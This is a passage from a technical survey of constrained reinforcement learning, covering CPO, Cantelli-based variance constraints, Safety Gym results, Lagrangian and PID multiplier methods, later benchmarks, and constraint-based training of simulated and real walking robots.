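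CPO can in principle limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds $\ell$. The designer redefines the cost of a run as 1 if the total exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a violation. But with a target of 2 percent, about 98 runs in 100 have a cost of 0. The estimates get noisier as the target gets stricter, which is when accuracy matters most.

Canary uses the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost, which every run with some cost helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

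$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}\quad\text{for } t>0.$$

Setting $t=\ell-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Bigl(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Bigr)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the factor on the left is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If total cost were normally distributed, about two would be enough.

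This caution lowers the reward of the agent that makes 100 decisions and has an allowance of 25 fast ones. Playing fast with probability 0.17 keeps the chance of exceeding the allowance under 2 percent and earns an average reward of about 5.0 per decision. Cantelli's inequality allows a probability of only about 0.07, which earns 4.4. Always playing slow earns 4, so relying on the inequality loses more than half of the available gain.

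To fit the variance into the trust-region method, Tangri and Calliess must write the squared total cost as a sum over single steps, which they do by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state. They then prove a bound like Proposition 2's on how far one update can violate the Cantelli condition. The bound contains the same factor, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_c/(1-\gamma_c)^2$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount on costs, plus terms that grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

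The paper lists two limitations of this theorem: it leaves out all estimation error, and its bound loosens without limit as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1. The experiments set $\gamma_c$ to exactly 1, which is possible because the runs are finite. This makes the bound's denominator zero, so the bound doesn't apply to any policy the researchers trained.

They tested Canary against four other methods, including CPO with the 0-or-1 cost, in three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each and a target violation rate of 2 percent. In EcoAnt a four-legged robot must run on a limited battery, in PointGoal an agent must reach targets and avoid hazards, and in IcyLake an agent must cross a small grid with icy tiles. The violation rates and rewards below are averages over the second half of training, and a run counts as compliant if its average violation rate met the target.

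| Task | Method | Violation rate | Compliant training runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

CPO settled at 1.5 to 3 times the permitted rate. Canary averaged well below the limit but earned less than half of CPO's reward in the two robot tasks. A method that limits the average cost of the worst runs matched Canary's 87 percent compliance in PointGoal and earned more reward there, but it had lower compliance than Canary in the other two tasks.

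Canary's success is harder to explain. The algorithm is designed to enforce a condition, based on Cantelli's inequality, that the mean cost be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 30 training runs ended up violating this condition. The mean cost in the median run was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6 and 3.8 percent. The actual rates were lower because the inequality allows for the worst possible cost distribution, and the real distributions were less extreme. The condition was conservative enough to make up for the optimizer's failure to satisfy it, much as the tightened cost had made up for CPO's approximations nine years earlier.

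However, a less cautious formula would have been dangerous. Tangri and Calliess calculate that assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the violation rate in EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

How much steadier Canary's estimates are also depends on the kind of cost. If nearly every run incurs some cost, as with battery use, nearly every run helps to estimate the mean and variance, however strict the target. If most runs cost nothing and a rare one ends in disaster, few runs help with these estimates, and Canary loses most of its advantage over the 0-or-1 cost.

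## Safety Gym and the success of Lagrangian methods

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), from OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods. CPO, which Achiam had co-invented two years earlier, did badly on this harder test. Lagrangian methods kept much closer to the limits, even though they react to violations only after they happen and guarantee nothing about any single update.

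### The case for constraints

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and in the real world some errors hurt people. Researchers had mostly avoided this danger by training in simulators. Ray and colleagues expected this to stop working for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, because those tasks are hard to simulate. The accompanying OpenAI announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble widgets. A barrier would protect nearby workers, but a system that operates in many settings can't always work behind one.

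Ray and colleagues argue against replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty on harm, because a designer cannot calculate the right penalty from a safety requirement without training the agent. A penalty can be too small, like the weight of 1 in Ant-Circle, or too large, like the weight of 5. Even a penalty that suits the finished policy does not limit harm during training. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

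Later measurements also show that the size of penalty agents can bear without losing much reward depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in five simulated tasks, and recorded the largest weight up to which agents kept more than 75 percent of the reward they earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. In the most sensitive task, agents lost at least a quarter of their reward at a weight of 3.

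Ray and colleagues also appeal to engineering practice, where safety requirements usually name hazards that a system must avoid. Once a system is safe enough, making it safer is of little use. A cost limit reflects this, while a weighted sum of reward and harm keeps trading one for the other at every level. Ray and colleagues reject defining a safe agent as one that can undo everything it does, because that would also forbid good actions that are irreversible. They recommend separating safety from task performance and using constraints to express it, but they do not endorse a particular algorithm.

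### Moving the problem around

Some safety researchers doubted that constraints help with the harder problem of alignment, which is getting an agent to do what its user intends. Reward functions that look correct can produce bad behaviour, and a constrained agent needs someone to specify a cost function as well. If the cost function omits some kind of harm, the agent may cause it freely. Ray and colleagues summarize the objection as the claim that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

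They reply that constraints are compatible with the methods alignment researchers were already developing. If a system can learn a reward function from human judgements, it can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that separating the two makes learning easier, because giving an agent separate signals for what to do and what not to do narrows the set of possibilities the learning algorithm has to search. Costs may also transfer better between tasks. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling doodads, but a cost function that penalizes hitting people applies to both.

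Ray and colleagues concede that a cost function can be wrong, whether a person writes it or a model learns it. They claim only that a separate cost may be easier to get right and to reuse. They did not test this claim, and Safety Gym could not have tested it because its simulator computes every cost exactly. Their example of reuse, a rule against hitting people, is also favourable because that rule applies almost everywhere. Rules for what a system may tell a patient about a drug, for instance, don't carry over to a child asking the same question. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences, for costs as well as rewards, among its three main open problems. Safe RLHF later combined the two for language models.

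### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The robot gets a small reward for moving in the right direction and a larger one for success.

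Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should avoid but can drive through. Vases are fragile objects that it must not touch or move, and pillars are rigid obstacles. In the button tasks, pressing the wrong button counts as unsafe, and moving objects called gremlins cross the robot's path. The robot senses all this through a coarse imitation of lidar, with a separate channel for each kind of object. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

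Every combination of robot and task has three levels. The nine environments at level 0 contain nothing unsafe and help researchers debug ordinary learning. The other 18 environments are constrained, with some unsafe elements at level 1 and many at level 2. The cost is 1 for any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the expected total cost of a 1,000-step episode, so a feasible policy may behave unsafely in 2.5 percent of steps on average. They also recorded the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode met the limit. Unlike the cost of the final policy, the cost rate includes every collision during training.

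### The results

The comparison covered five algorithms. TRPO and PPO maximize reward without regard to cost. PPO is widely used and limits policy changes by a simpler method than TRPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier on the cost, and the fifth algorithm is CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, so 0.5 would mean half of PPO's excess.

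| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40 percent of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods removed more than 97 percent, but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that doesn't, so the Lagrangian methods clearly rank higher. OpenAI's announcement described the result as "overturning a previous result in the field", namely the 2017 comparison by Achiam and colleagues.

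Results differed greatly between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's reward with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 with Doggo. With Doggo, both methods exceeded the cost limit by at most about 2 percent as much as PPO did, but a robot that makes little progress can easily stay near the limit. Doggo could learn to walk without constraints, and the simpler robots could learn to be safe, but none of the constrained methods taught Doggo to walk safely. CPO earned 0.552 of PPO's reward with Doggo, but exceeded the limit by 1.065 times as much as unconstrained PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian's relative reward also fell from 0.509 at level 1 to 0.153 at level 2, which has more hazards.

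Each result is an average of three training runs. Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and warned that the numbers don't show the best each could do.

The Safety Gym experiments also used CPO without the tightened cost that had served as its safety margin in 2017, but the Lagrangian methods had no margin either and did not need one.

### Why the weaker promise did better

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than those previously used to test CPO. That explanation does not account for why the Lagrangian methods, which use similar approximations, did so well. The likely reason is that the methods respond differently to persistent errors.

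Suppose that CPO's surrogate underestimates the cost of every new policy by the same amount $e$, as it did in the corridor example. At each update, CPO measures the current cost $J_C(\pi_k)$ and plans a change that brings the estimated cost exactly to the limit $d$. The true cost of the next policy is then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) = J_C(\pi_k) + \bigl(d-J_C(\pi_k)\bigr) + e = d+e.$$

The next update starts from a cost of $d+e$, is meant to reduce it by $e$, and ends up at $d+e$ again. CPO measures the overshoot every time but never corrects it, because it computes its multiplier from scratch and keeps no record of past errors. A Lagrangian method would add $\eta e$ to the multiplier in every round until the multiplier was large enough to bring the cost down, whatever caused the error.

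The multiplier's bound on the average overshoot also applies to neural networks, because it holds however badly the learner chooses the policy. After $K$ rounds, the average is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

In Safety Gym, the Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 rounds. If the step size were 0.05 and the Lagrange multiplier rose from 0 to 5, the average cost over training could exceed the limit of 25 by at most 0.3. With a discount of 0.995 and an advantage term of 1, CPO's bound allows an overshoot of about 5,600.

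CPO's bound applies to each policy, while the multiplier's bound applies only to the average over training, so individual policies can be far over the limit. The multiplier's bound is also uninformative if the multiplier keeps rising because no feasible policy exists. A designer can see the multiplier rising, but nobody can measure the advantage term in CPO's bound.

### Duality for neural networks

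The multiplier's arithmetic limits cost and says nothing about reward. For that, Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality. Paternain and colleagues extended their result from arbitrary policies to parametrized ones, which include neural networks. Their condition is that the network can imitate any policy closely: in every state, the absolute differences between the network's action probabilities and those of the imitated policy must add up to at most $\epsilon$. Errors in single decisions change which states the agent visits later, but the resulting difference in state-action frequencies is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $P^*$ is the best constrained reward over all policies and $D^*_\theta$ is the lowest dual bound for the network, then

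$$P^* \;\ge\; D_\theta^* \;\ge\; P^*-\bigl(B_0+\|\lambda^*_\epsilon\|_1 B\bigr)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

$B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda^*_\epsilon$ contains the optimal multipliers for slightly tightened limits. With $B_0=B=1$, a multiplier of 6, a discount of 0.99 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 7 out of a possible total reward of 100.

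The networks that control most simulated robots can't achieve an $\epsilon$ that small. As Paternain and colleagues point out, these networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Suppose that a good policy meets a pillar and steers left half the time and right the other half. A bell curve centred between left and right would steer the robot into the pillar. A narrow bell curve comes closest to the good policy by always choosing one side, which makes $\epsilon$ about 1. The bound then allows a loss of 700 out of a possible 100, so it excludes nothing. Such a network may still do well, since the robot loses little by always steering left, but the theorem doesn't show this.

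Paternain and colleagues also prove that the dual bound in a primal-dual algorithm converges to within a margin of the optimal reward. They assume that for every multiplier the learner finds a policy within $\delta$ of the best one the network can represent, and they justify this by the good record of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The theorem does not show whether the last iterate meets the cost limit. In the one-state example, the policies cycled without any of them coming close to the optimum, even though the dual value was close to it in every round.

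Their experiment matches the scope of the theorem. An agent with a tabular policy crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When the researchers solved the problem exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap vanished. With a single gradient step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. When they grouped neighbouring states to imitate a less flexible policy, the gap grew, and with very coarse groups the agent failed to learn the task.

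### Overshoot and the PID multiplier

Proofs that primal-dual methods converge generally require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may violate the limit for many rounds before the multiplier is large enough to stop it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found overshoot or slowly settling oscillations in most Safety Gym environments. In their example, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, because it rises for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The agent then overcorrects.

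The one-state example shows the mechanism. Let the agent adjust its probability $p$ of playing fast gradually, in the direction that improves the combined objective, while the multiplier follows the overshoot at rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot p = 6-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(p-0.25).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives $\ddot p=-\alpha\,(p-0.25)$, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so the probability oscillates around 0.25 forever. Curvature in the reward and cost functions generally damps such oscillations, but both functions are linear in this example.

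Stooke and colleagues recognized the multiplier update as integral control, in which a controller reacts to the accumulated error. Industrial controllers usually add a term for the current error and one for its rate of change, and this combination is called PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control. If the multiplier also responds to changes in cost, so that $\dot\lambda=\alpha\,(p-0.25)+\beta\dot p$, the result is

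$$\ddot p+\beta\dot p+\alpha\,(p-0.25)=0.$$

The new term is friction, and $p$ settles at 0.25. In training, the rule is

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\partial\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the current overshoot, $I$ is the running total of overshoots (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier. With $K_I=0.01$ and $K_P=1$, an overshoot of 20 adds 0.2 to the multiplier per round through the running total and 20 at once through the proportional term. (The real program smooths the proportional and derivative terms, because single measurements of cost are noisy.) When the cost returns to the limit, the 20 disappears and the 0.2 remains.

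With PPO as the base algorithm, proportional control damped Doggo's cost oscillations in a button task at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while keeping reward high. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude. Raising $K_I$ alone removed the oscillations, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes and the reward fell. With proportional control, most oscillations fell to the noise level for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high up to about 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total violation during training for most values of $K_I$ in all four environments tested, with four runs per setting. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

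They also made the settings easier to transfer. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the best Lagrange multiplier ten times larger, so the controller needs new settings. Rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient fixed this in PointGoal1, where the learning curves were nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

Stooke and colleagues called their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym. They got Doggo to earn reward under a limit, which the 2019 methods could not do, but their limits were two to eight times looser and their network had memory. They tuned the controller by hand and left a rigorous analysis to future work. The convergence proofs don't cover a multiplier that changes this fast, but the bound on average overshoot still holds because the running total $I$ adds up every overshoot.

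*Saute RL* (2022), by another group, found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. In a car navigation task, the PID multiplier lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the worst 1 percent of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 68 for an agent that ignored the cost.

### Measuring harm during training

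Stooke and colleagues also measured harm differently, adding up only the cost above the limit in each round. Ray and colleagues had considered such a measure but preferred the cost rate, because equal total costs usually mean equal harm, whether or not the harm stays below a limit. They acknowledged that the cost rate can't distinguish a steady agent from one that swings between very safe and very unsafe.

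Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the cost rate also ignores how unsafe steps cluster. They compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They argue that the second is better because a long violation does more harm and because exploring near the boundary teaches the agent where the boundary is. Their measure, EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps), takes the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode as a share of the episode's length, keeps the highest share in each batch, and averages these over the batches.

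The one-state example shows how far the measures can differ. One agent plays fast with probability 0.25 throughout. The other follows the cycle from the first section, always playing fast for one round and then always playing slow for three. Each trains for 1,000 rounds, with one 50-step episode per round.

| Measure | Steady agent | Cycling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of expected overshoots | 0 | 187.5 |
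| EMCC | about 0.05 | 0.25 |

The right measure depends on the harm. For a robot that crosses a contaminated area, total exposure may be all that matters, and the cost rate is the best summary. If a person can avoid one mistake but not ten in a row, EMCC reflects the danger better.

Eckel and colleagues also built Circle2D, a small task in which an agent tries to get as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle. At the easiest of four levels, only two of five algorithms ever reached the best permitted spot, and neither was TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO. At the next level, the only algorithm to reach it within the cost limit used a smooth barrier function instead of a multiplier, and at the two hardest levels none did. Each result comes from three runs.

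Whichever measure is used, algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep collecting unsafe experiences to learn about them. Ray and colleagues describe this problem in their conclusion, and it applies to every algorithm they tested. They expected methods that remember past data or learn a model of the environment to do better.

### Later benchmarks

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counted Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Other researchers built their own benchmarks and tested the Lagrangian methods again.

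*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) compared algorithms on 16 tasks with a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant, tuning each algorithm separately for each task and judging only the final policies. TRPO-Lagrangian beat the other constrained methods in 10 of the 16 tasks. It and CPO each met the cost limit in 13 tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian's reward averaged 48 percent of unconstrained TRPO's, compared with 35 percent for CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian did worse where rewards and costs were rare events, such as touching a bomb. No single choice of settings worked across all tasks, so using a multiplier still required the tuning that constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

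*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Several members of this group, most of them at Peking University, also built Safe RLHF. *OmniSafe* (2023) is a software library for such experiments, and its documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for Safety-Gymnasium with the same limit of 25. The table below summarizes eight navigation tasks, derived from Safety Gym's goal and button tasks, and six velocity tasks, in which a robot must run without going too fast.

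| Method | Navigation: average cost | Navigation: tasks over the limit | Navigation: average reward | Velocity: tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 182 | 8 of 8 | 27.9 | 6 of 6 |
| CPO | 40 | 8 of 8 | 7.8 | 0 of 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33 | 5 of 8 | 4.6 | 1 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 29 | 6 of 8 | 8.0 | 1 of 6 |
| PPO with PID | 30 | 6 of 8 | 2.2 | 0 of 6 |
| TRPO with PID | 24 | 4 of 8 | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
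| TRPO with early termination | 24 | 0 of 8 | 10.2 | 0 of 6 |

The ranking in navigation agrees with the 2019 result, but the gaps are much smaller. CPO's violation relative to PPO, the measure Ray and colleagues used, is about 0.16 in OmniSafe's table, compared with 0.593 in 2019, and its relative reward is about 0.27, compared with 0.784. OmniSafe's table has no pushing tasks and no Doggo, but a change this large still suggests that much of CPO's poor showing in 2019 came from the particular implementation and settings. Three of TRPO-Lagrangian's six violations are smaller than 2 cost units, whereas CPO's smallest is nearly 4. Small gaps in the table mean little, because each figure comes from only a handful of evaluations and the standard deviations often exceed the differences.

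CPO met every limit in the velocity tasks. Its predictions about the next policy may be more accurate there than in navigation, because the cost depends on the robot's own speed, which the robot senses and controls directly, rather than on objects that the simulator scatters at random.

Several constrained agents neither learned the navigation tasks nor stayed within the cost limit. On the harder button task with the car, CPO had a return of 0.17 and a cost of 49, while unconstrained TRPO had a return of 20.5.

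The last row of the table shows a cruder approach, which ends an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit of 25. The cost therefore can't exceed the limit, and in navigation this approach earned more reward than any of the Lagrangian methods. Stopping does no harm in a simulator, and a robot arm in a factory can also stop, but a car on a motorway can't simply do so. Stopping also doesn't undo earlier collisions.

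Lagrangian methods remain the usual starting point. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) states that they "dominate model-free safe RL", where agents learn without a model of the environment. It also notes that the popular versions lack formal safety guarantees, and that methods with guarantees often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as an initial policy that is already feasible. *SGPC* (2026) describes the common recipe, which is to take a standard algorithm, train one network to predict reward and another to predict cost, and add a multiplier. It proposes a policy constraint that can be added to such algorithms to make training more stable.

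Researchers are still working on the oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to produce a multiplier for each state, and claims steadier training and a proof of convergence to an optimal policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that the classical multiplier and the PID version still oscillate and often violate limits, because they are sensitive to their settings and react late. They replace the controller with active disturbance rejection control, a newer approach from control engineering that includes the other two as special cases. They report that it reduces the number of violations by up to 74 percent and their size by up to 89 percent, though they tested it only in simulation.

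## Walking robots and data-centre cooling

All the robots in the experiments described so far were simulated. Around 2023, several groups began training controllers for real walking robots under limits on joint torque, speed and contact. By then Google and DeepMind had let a learned controller run the cooling at two sites under 83 constraints. The robots learned in simulation, where a fall does no damage, while the cooling controller learned on working plants, so the engineers enforced the limits in very different ways.

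### Fewer rewards, more limits

Engineers train a legged robot's policy network in a simulator, then copy it to the robot. During training they randomly vary friction, motor behaviour, sensor noise and delays. This technique, called domain randomization, is meant to make the real robot look like one more variation of the simulated one.

A walking robot's reward is usually a weighted sum of many terms, such as following the commanded speed, saving torque and not dragging the feet. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) counted between 6 and 14 terms in earlier controllers and wrote that tuning them often takes several months. They kept three rewards, for following commands, low torque and smooth motion, and turned the rest into 11 constraints.

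Six of these constraints limit how often something happens. The torque cost of a step, for example, is the share of joints whose torque is outside the motor's specified range, and its average must stay below 0.025. The same limit applies to joint angles, joint speeds, body contact with the ground, and the height and tilt of the trunk. The other five limit the average of a physical quantity. For example, a four-legged robot's feet may slide at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average.

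Their training method, a modified form of Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), has no Lagrange multiplier. For each cost it adds $\log(d-J_c)/t$ to the objective, a barrier that falls towards minus infinity as the cost nears its limit. In the one-state example, the agent would maximize $6p+\log(0.25-p)/t$. At the best $p$, the barrier's slope $1/(t(0.25-p))$ equals 6 and acts as the multiplier. With $t=100$, the value used in the paper, the agent settles at about 0.248, just inside the limit. The logarithm is undefined when a policy exceeds a limit, as most untrained policies do, so Kim and colleagues temporarily raise each limit to just above the current cost and lower it as the cost falls.

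They trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, and all seven met every limit in simulation. They changed only one reward weight and a few limits that depend on body size between robots. A controller with 12 reward terms, tuned for their own robot Raibo, walked poorly when they applied it unchanged to a robot twice as heavy.

A small demonstration started with a simulated robot that scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and did not trot. Fixing these problems by adjusting reward weights alone took nine training runs. One weight stopped the sliding but slowed the robot too much, and the weight that later fixed the gait made the sliding slightly worse. With constraints, it took three runs, one per problem. The researchers picked the trial weights themselves, mostly in hundredfold jumps, so nine runs may not be typical.

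Three rewards and 11 constraints still add up to 14 things to specify, as many as in the longest reward function they counted. The advantage is that the constraint limits are in physical units. Software can read torque and speed ranges from the robot's description file, and a designer who wants the feet to clear the ground by 7 centimetres can enter that value directly.

### Aiming for no violations

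Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared five algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, whose joint speeds had to stay below 6 radians per second. They set the cost limit to zero because they wanted no violations. This breaks Slater's condition, so the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian can only rise. In their first attempt with PPO-Lagrangian, the robot earned a reward of 1.7, compared with 25 without constraints. They had to search for a starting value and a step size that worked.

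The method they chose, N-P3O, subtracts $\kappa\max\{0,J_c-d\}$ from the objective, with a weight $\kappa$ that doesn't depend on violations. Because it penalizes only cost above the limit, it avoids the abrupt switch of an ordinary fixed penalty. In the one-state example, any $\kappa$ above 6 makes $p=0.25$ the single best choice. But when the limit is zero, all cost is above it, so the method is nearly the same as the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues argued against.

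N-P3O broke the speed limit 0.49 times per episode, compared with 533 for unconstrained PPO, and earned about 3 percent less reward. The "N" stands for normalization, which rescales the reward and cost estimates to the same spread. With normalization, a weight of 1 succeeded on the first try, while the version without it needed five tries and a weight of 120. A cost function that counted violations produced the fewest, while one that squared the excess speed produced about five times as many, but smaller ones. The published conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

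*CaT* ("constraints as terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method that adds only a few lines of code to PPO. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1-\delta$, as if the episode had ended with probability $\delta$. The value of $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation. For example, a $\delta$ of 0.25 removes a quarter of the robot's future reward.

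This is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the one-state example with a discount of 0.99, always playing slow is worth 396. Always playing fast is worth less once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.5 percent, so the agent always plays fast below that value and never above it. CaT therefore can't aim for a cost of 0.25, but a torque limit that should hold at every step doesn't require that. Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a bound on the probability of a violation, but the training objective doesn't include the bound, so they can only find the violation rate by measuring it afterwards.

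Their robot, Solo-12, is a light four-legged machine trained with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits of 3 newton-metres of torque and 16 radians per second on each joint and 50 newtons of force on each foot. Collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces can end all future reward at once. For the other constraints, the maximum $\delta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which leaves the robot room to explore. With every constraint equally strict from the start, the robot learned nothing, presumably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit.

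On flat ground in simulation, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, while the CaT researchers' reproduction of N-P3O exceeded it 8 percent of the time and earned less reward. This is hard to reconcile with N-P3O's near-perfect record at ETH Zürich, although the CaT task had far more constraints and the reproduction used a different kind of cost function. Kim and colleagues also found their own method better than P3O. Each group's method won in its own comparison, so the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than any single paper suggests.

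### What the real robots did

| Work | Limit | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Raibo | Joint angle, speed and torque each out of range at most 2.5% of the time, averaged over joints | 1.5%, 0.4%, 0.1% | 0.7%, 0.1%, 0.2% |
| Lee and colleagues, ANYmal C in the comparison, a robot with wheeled legs on hardware | Joint speed of 6 radians per second | 0.49 violations per episode | Two short speed peaks over the limit at a 20 cm step |
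| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | Torque of 3 newton-metres in every joint | 0.5% of the time | 0.08% to 1.1% of the time, depending on the obstacle |

Kim and colleagues come closest to claiming that the limits hold on the real robot. They recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo walking outdoors and report that it satisfied its constraints, but its sensors could check only three of the 11. The torque limit is also looser than it appears because the cost is averaged over 12 joints. One joint could exceed its torque range 30 percent of the time, and the average would be only 0.025 if the others never did. The measured torque cost was 0.002, far below this but twice the simulated value.

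Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current approaches have trouble enforcing hard constraints. On hardware, both their constrained policy and an ordinary PPO policy sometimes broke the speed and torque limits. The constrained policy did so less, and it slowed down before stepping off a block, while the PPO policy sped up. The researchers had set the limits at 6 radians per second and 75 newton-metres, though the motors could manage about 8 and 100, so a peak over the training limit could still be within what the motor can stand.

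Solo-12 attempted a course of stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its own body, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. Its average violation rate was 0.5 percent, or one control step every four seconds. It completed 79 percent of attempts, but often would not climb the stairs sideways. When the researchers also made following commands a constraint, success rose to 91 percent and violations to 1.7 percent.

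Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* that limits that work on four-legged robots often make a humanoid too cautious, or stop it from learning at all, because far fewer policies satisfy them on a humanoid. They cite *ECO* (2026), which uses a Lagrangian method to limit a humanoid's energy use and uneven gait. Their method, DeCap, extends CaT with separate limits for the upper and lower body. An arm joint may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and a leg joint at up to 600.

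DeCap begins to cut future reward at 70 percent of a limit. An arm joint at 85 percent of its limit cuts the robot's future reward by more than a third at each step, so the effective limit is well below the nominal one. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, DeCap reduced the rate of change of upper-body commands by a factor of 2.5 compared with smoothness rewards. In simulation, however, ordinary smoothness rewards gave steadier legs than plain CaT did.

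### Why a limit met in simulation can fail

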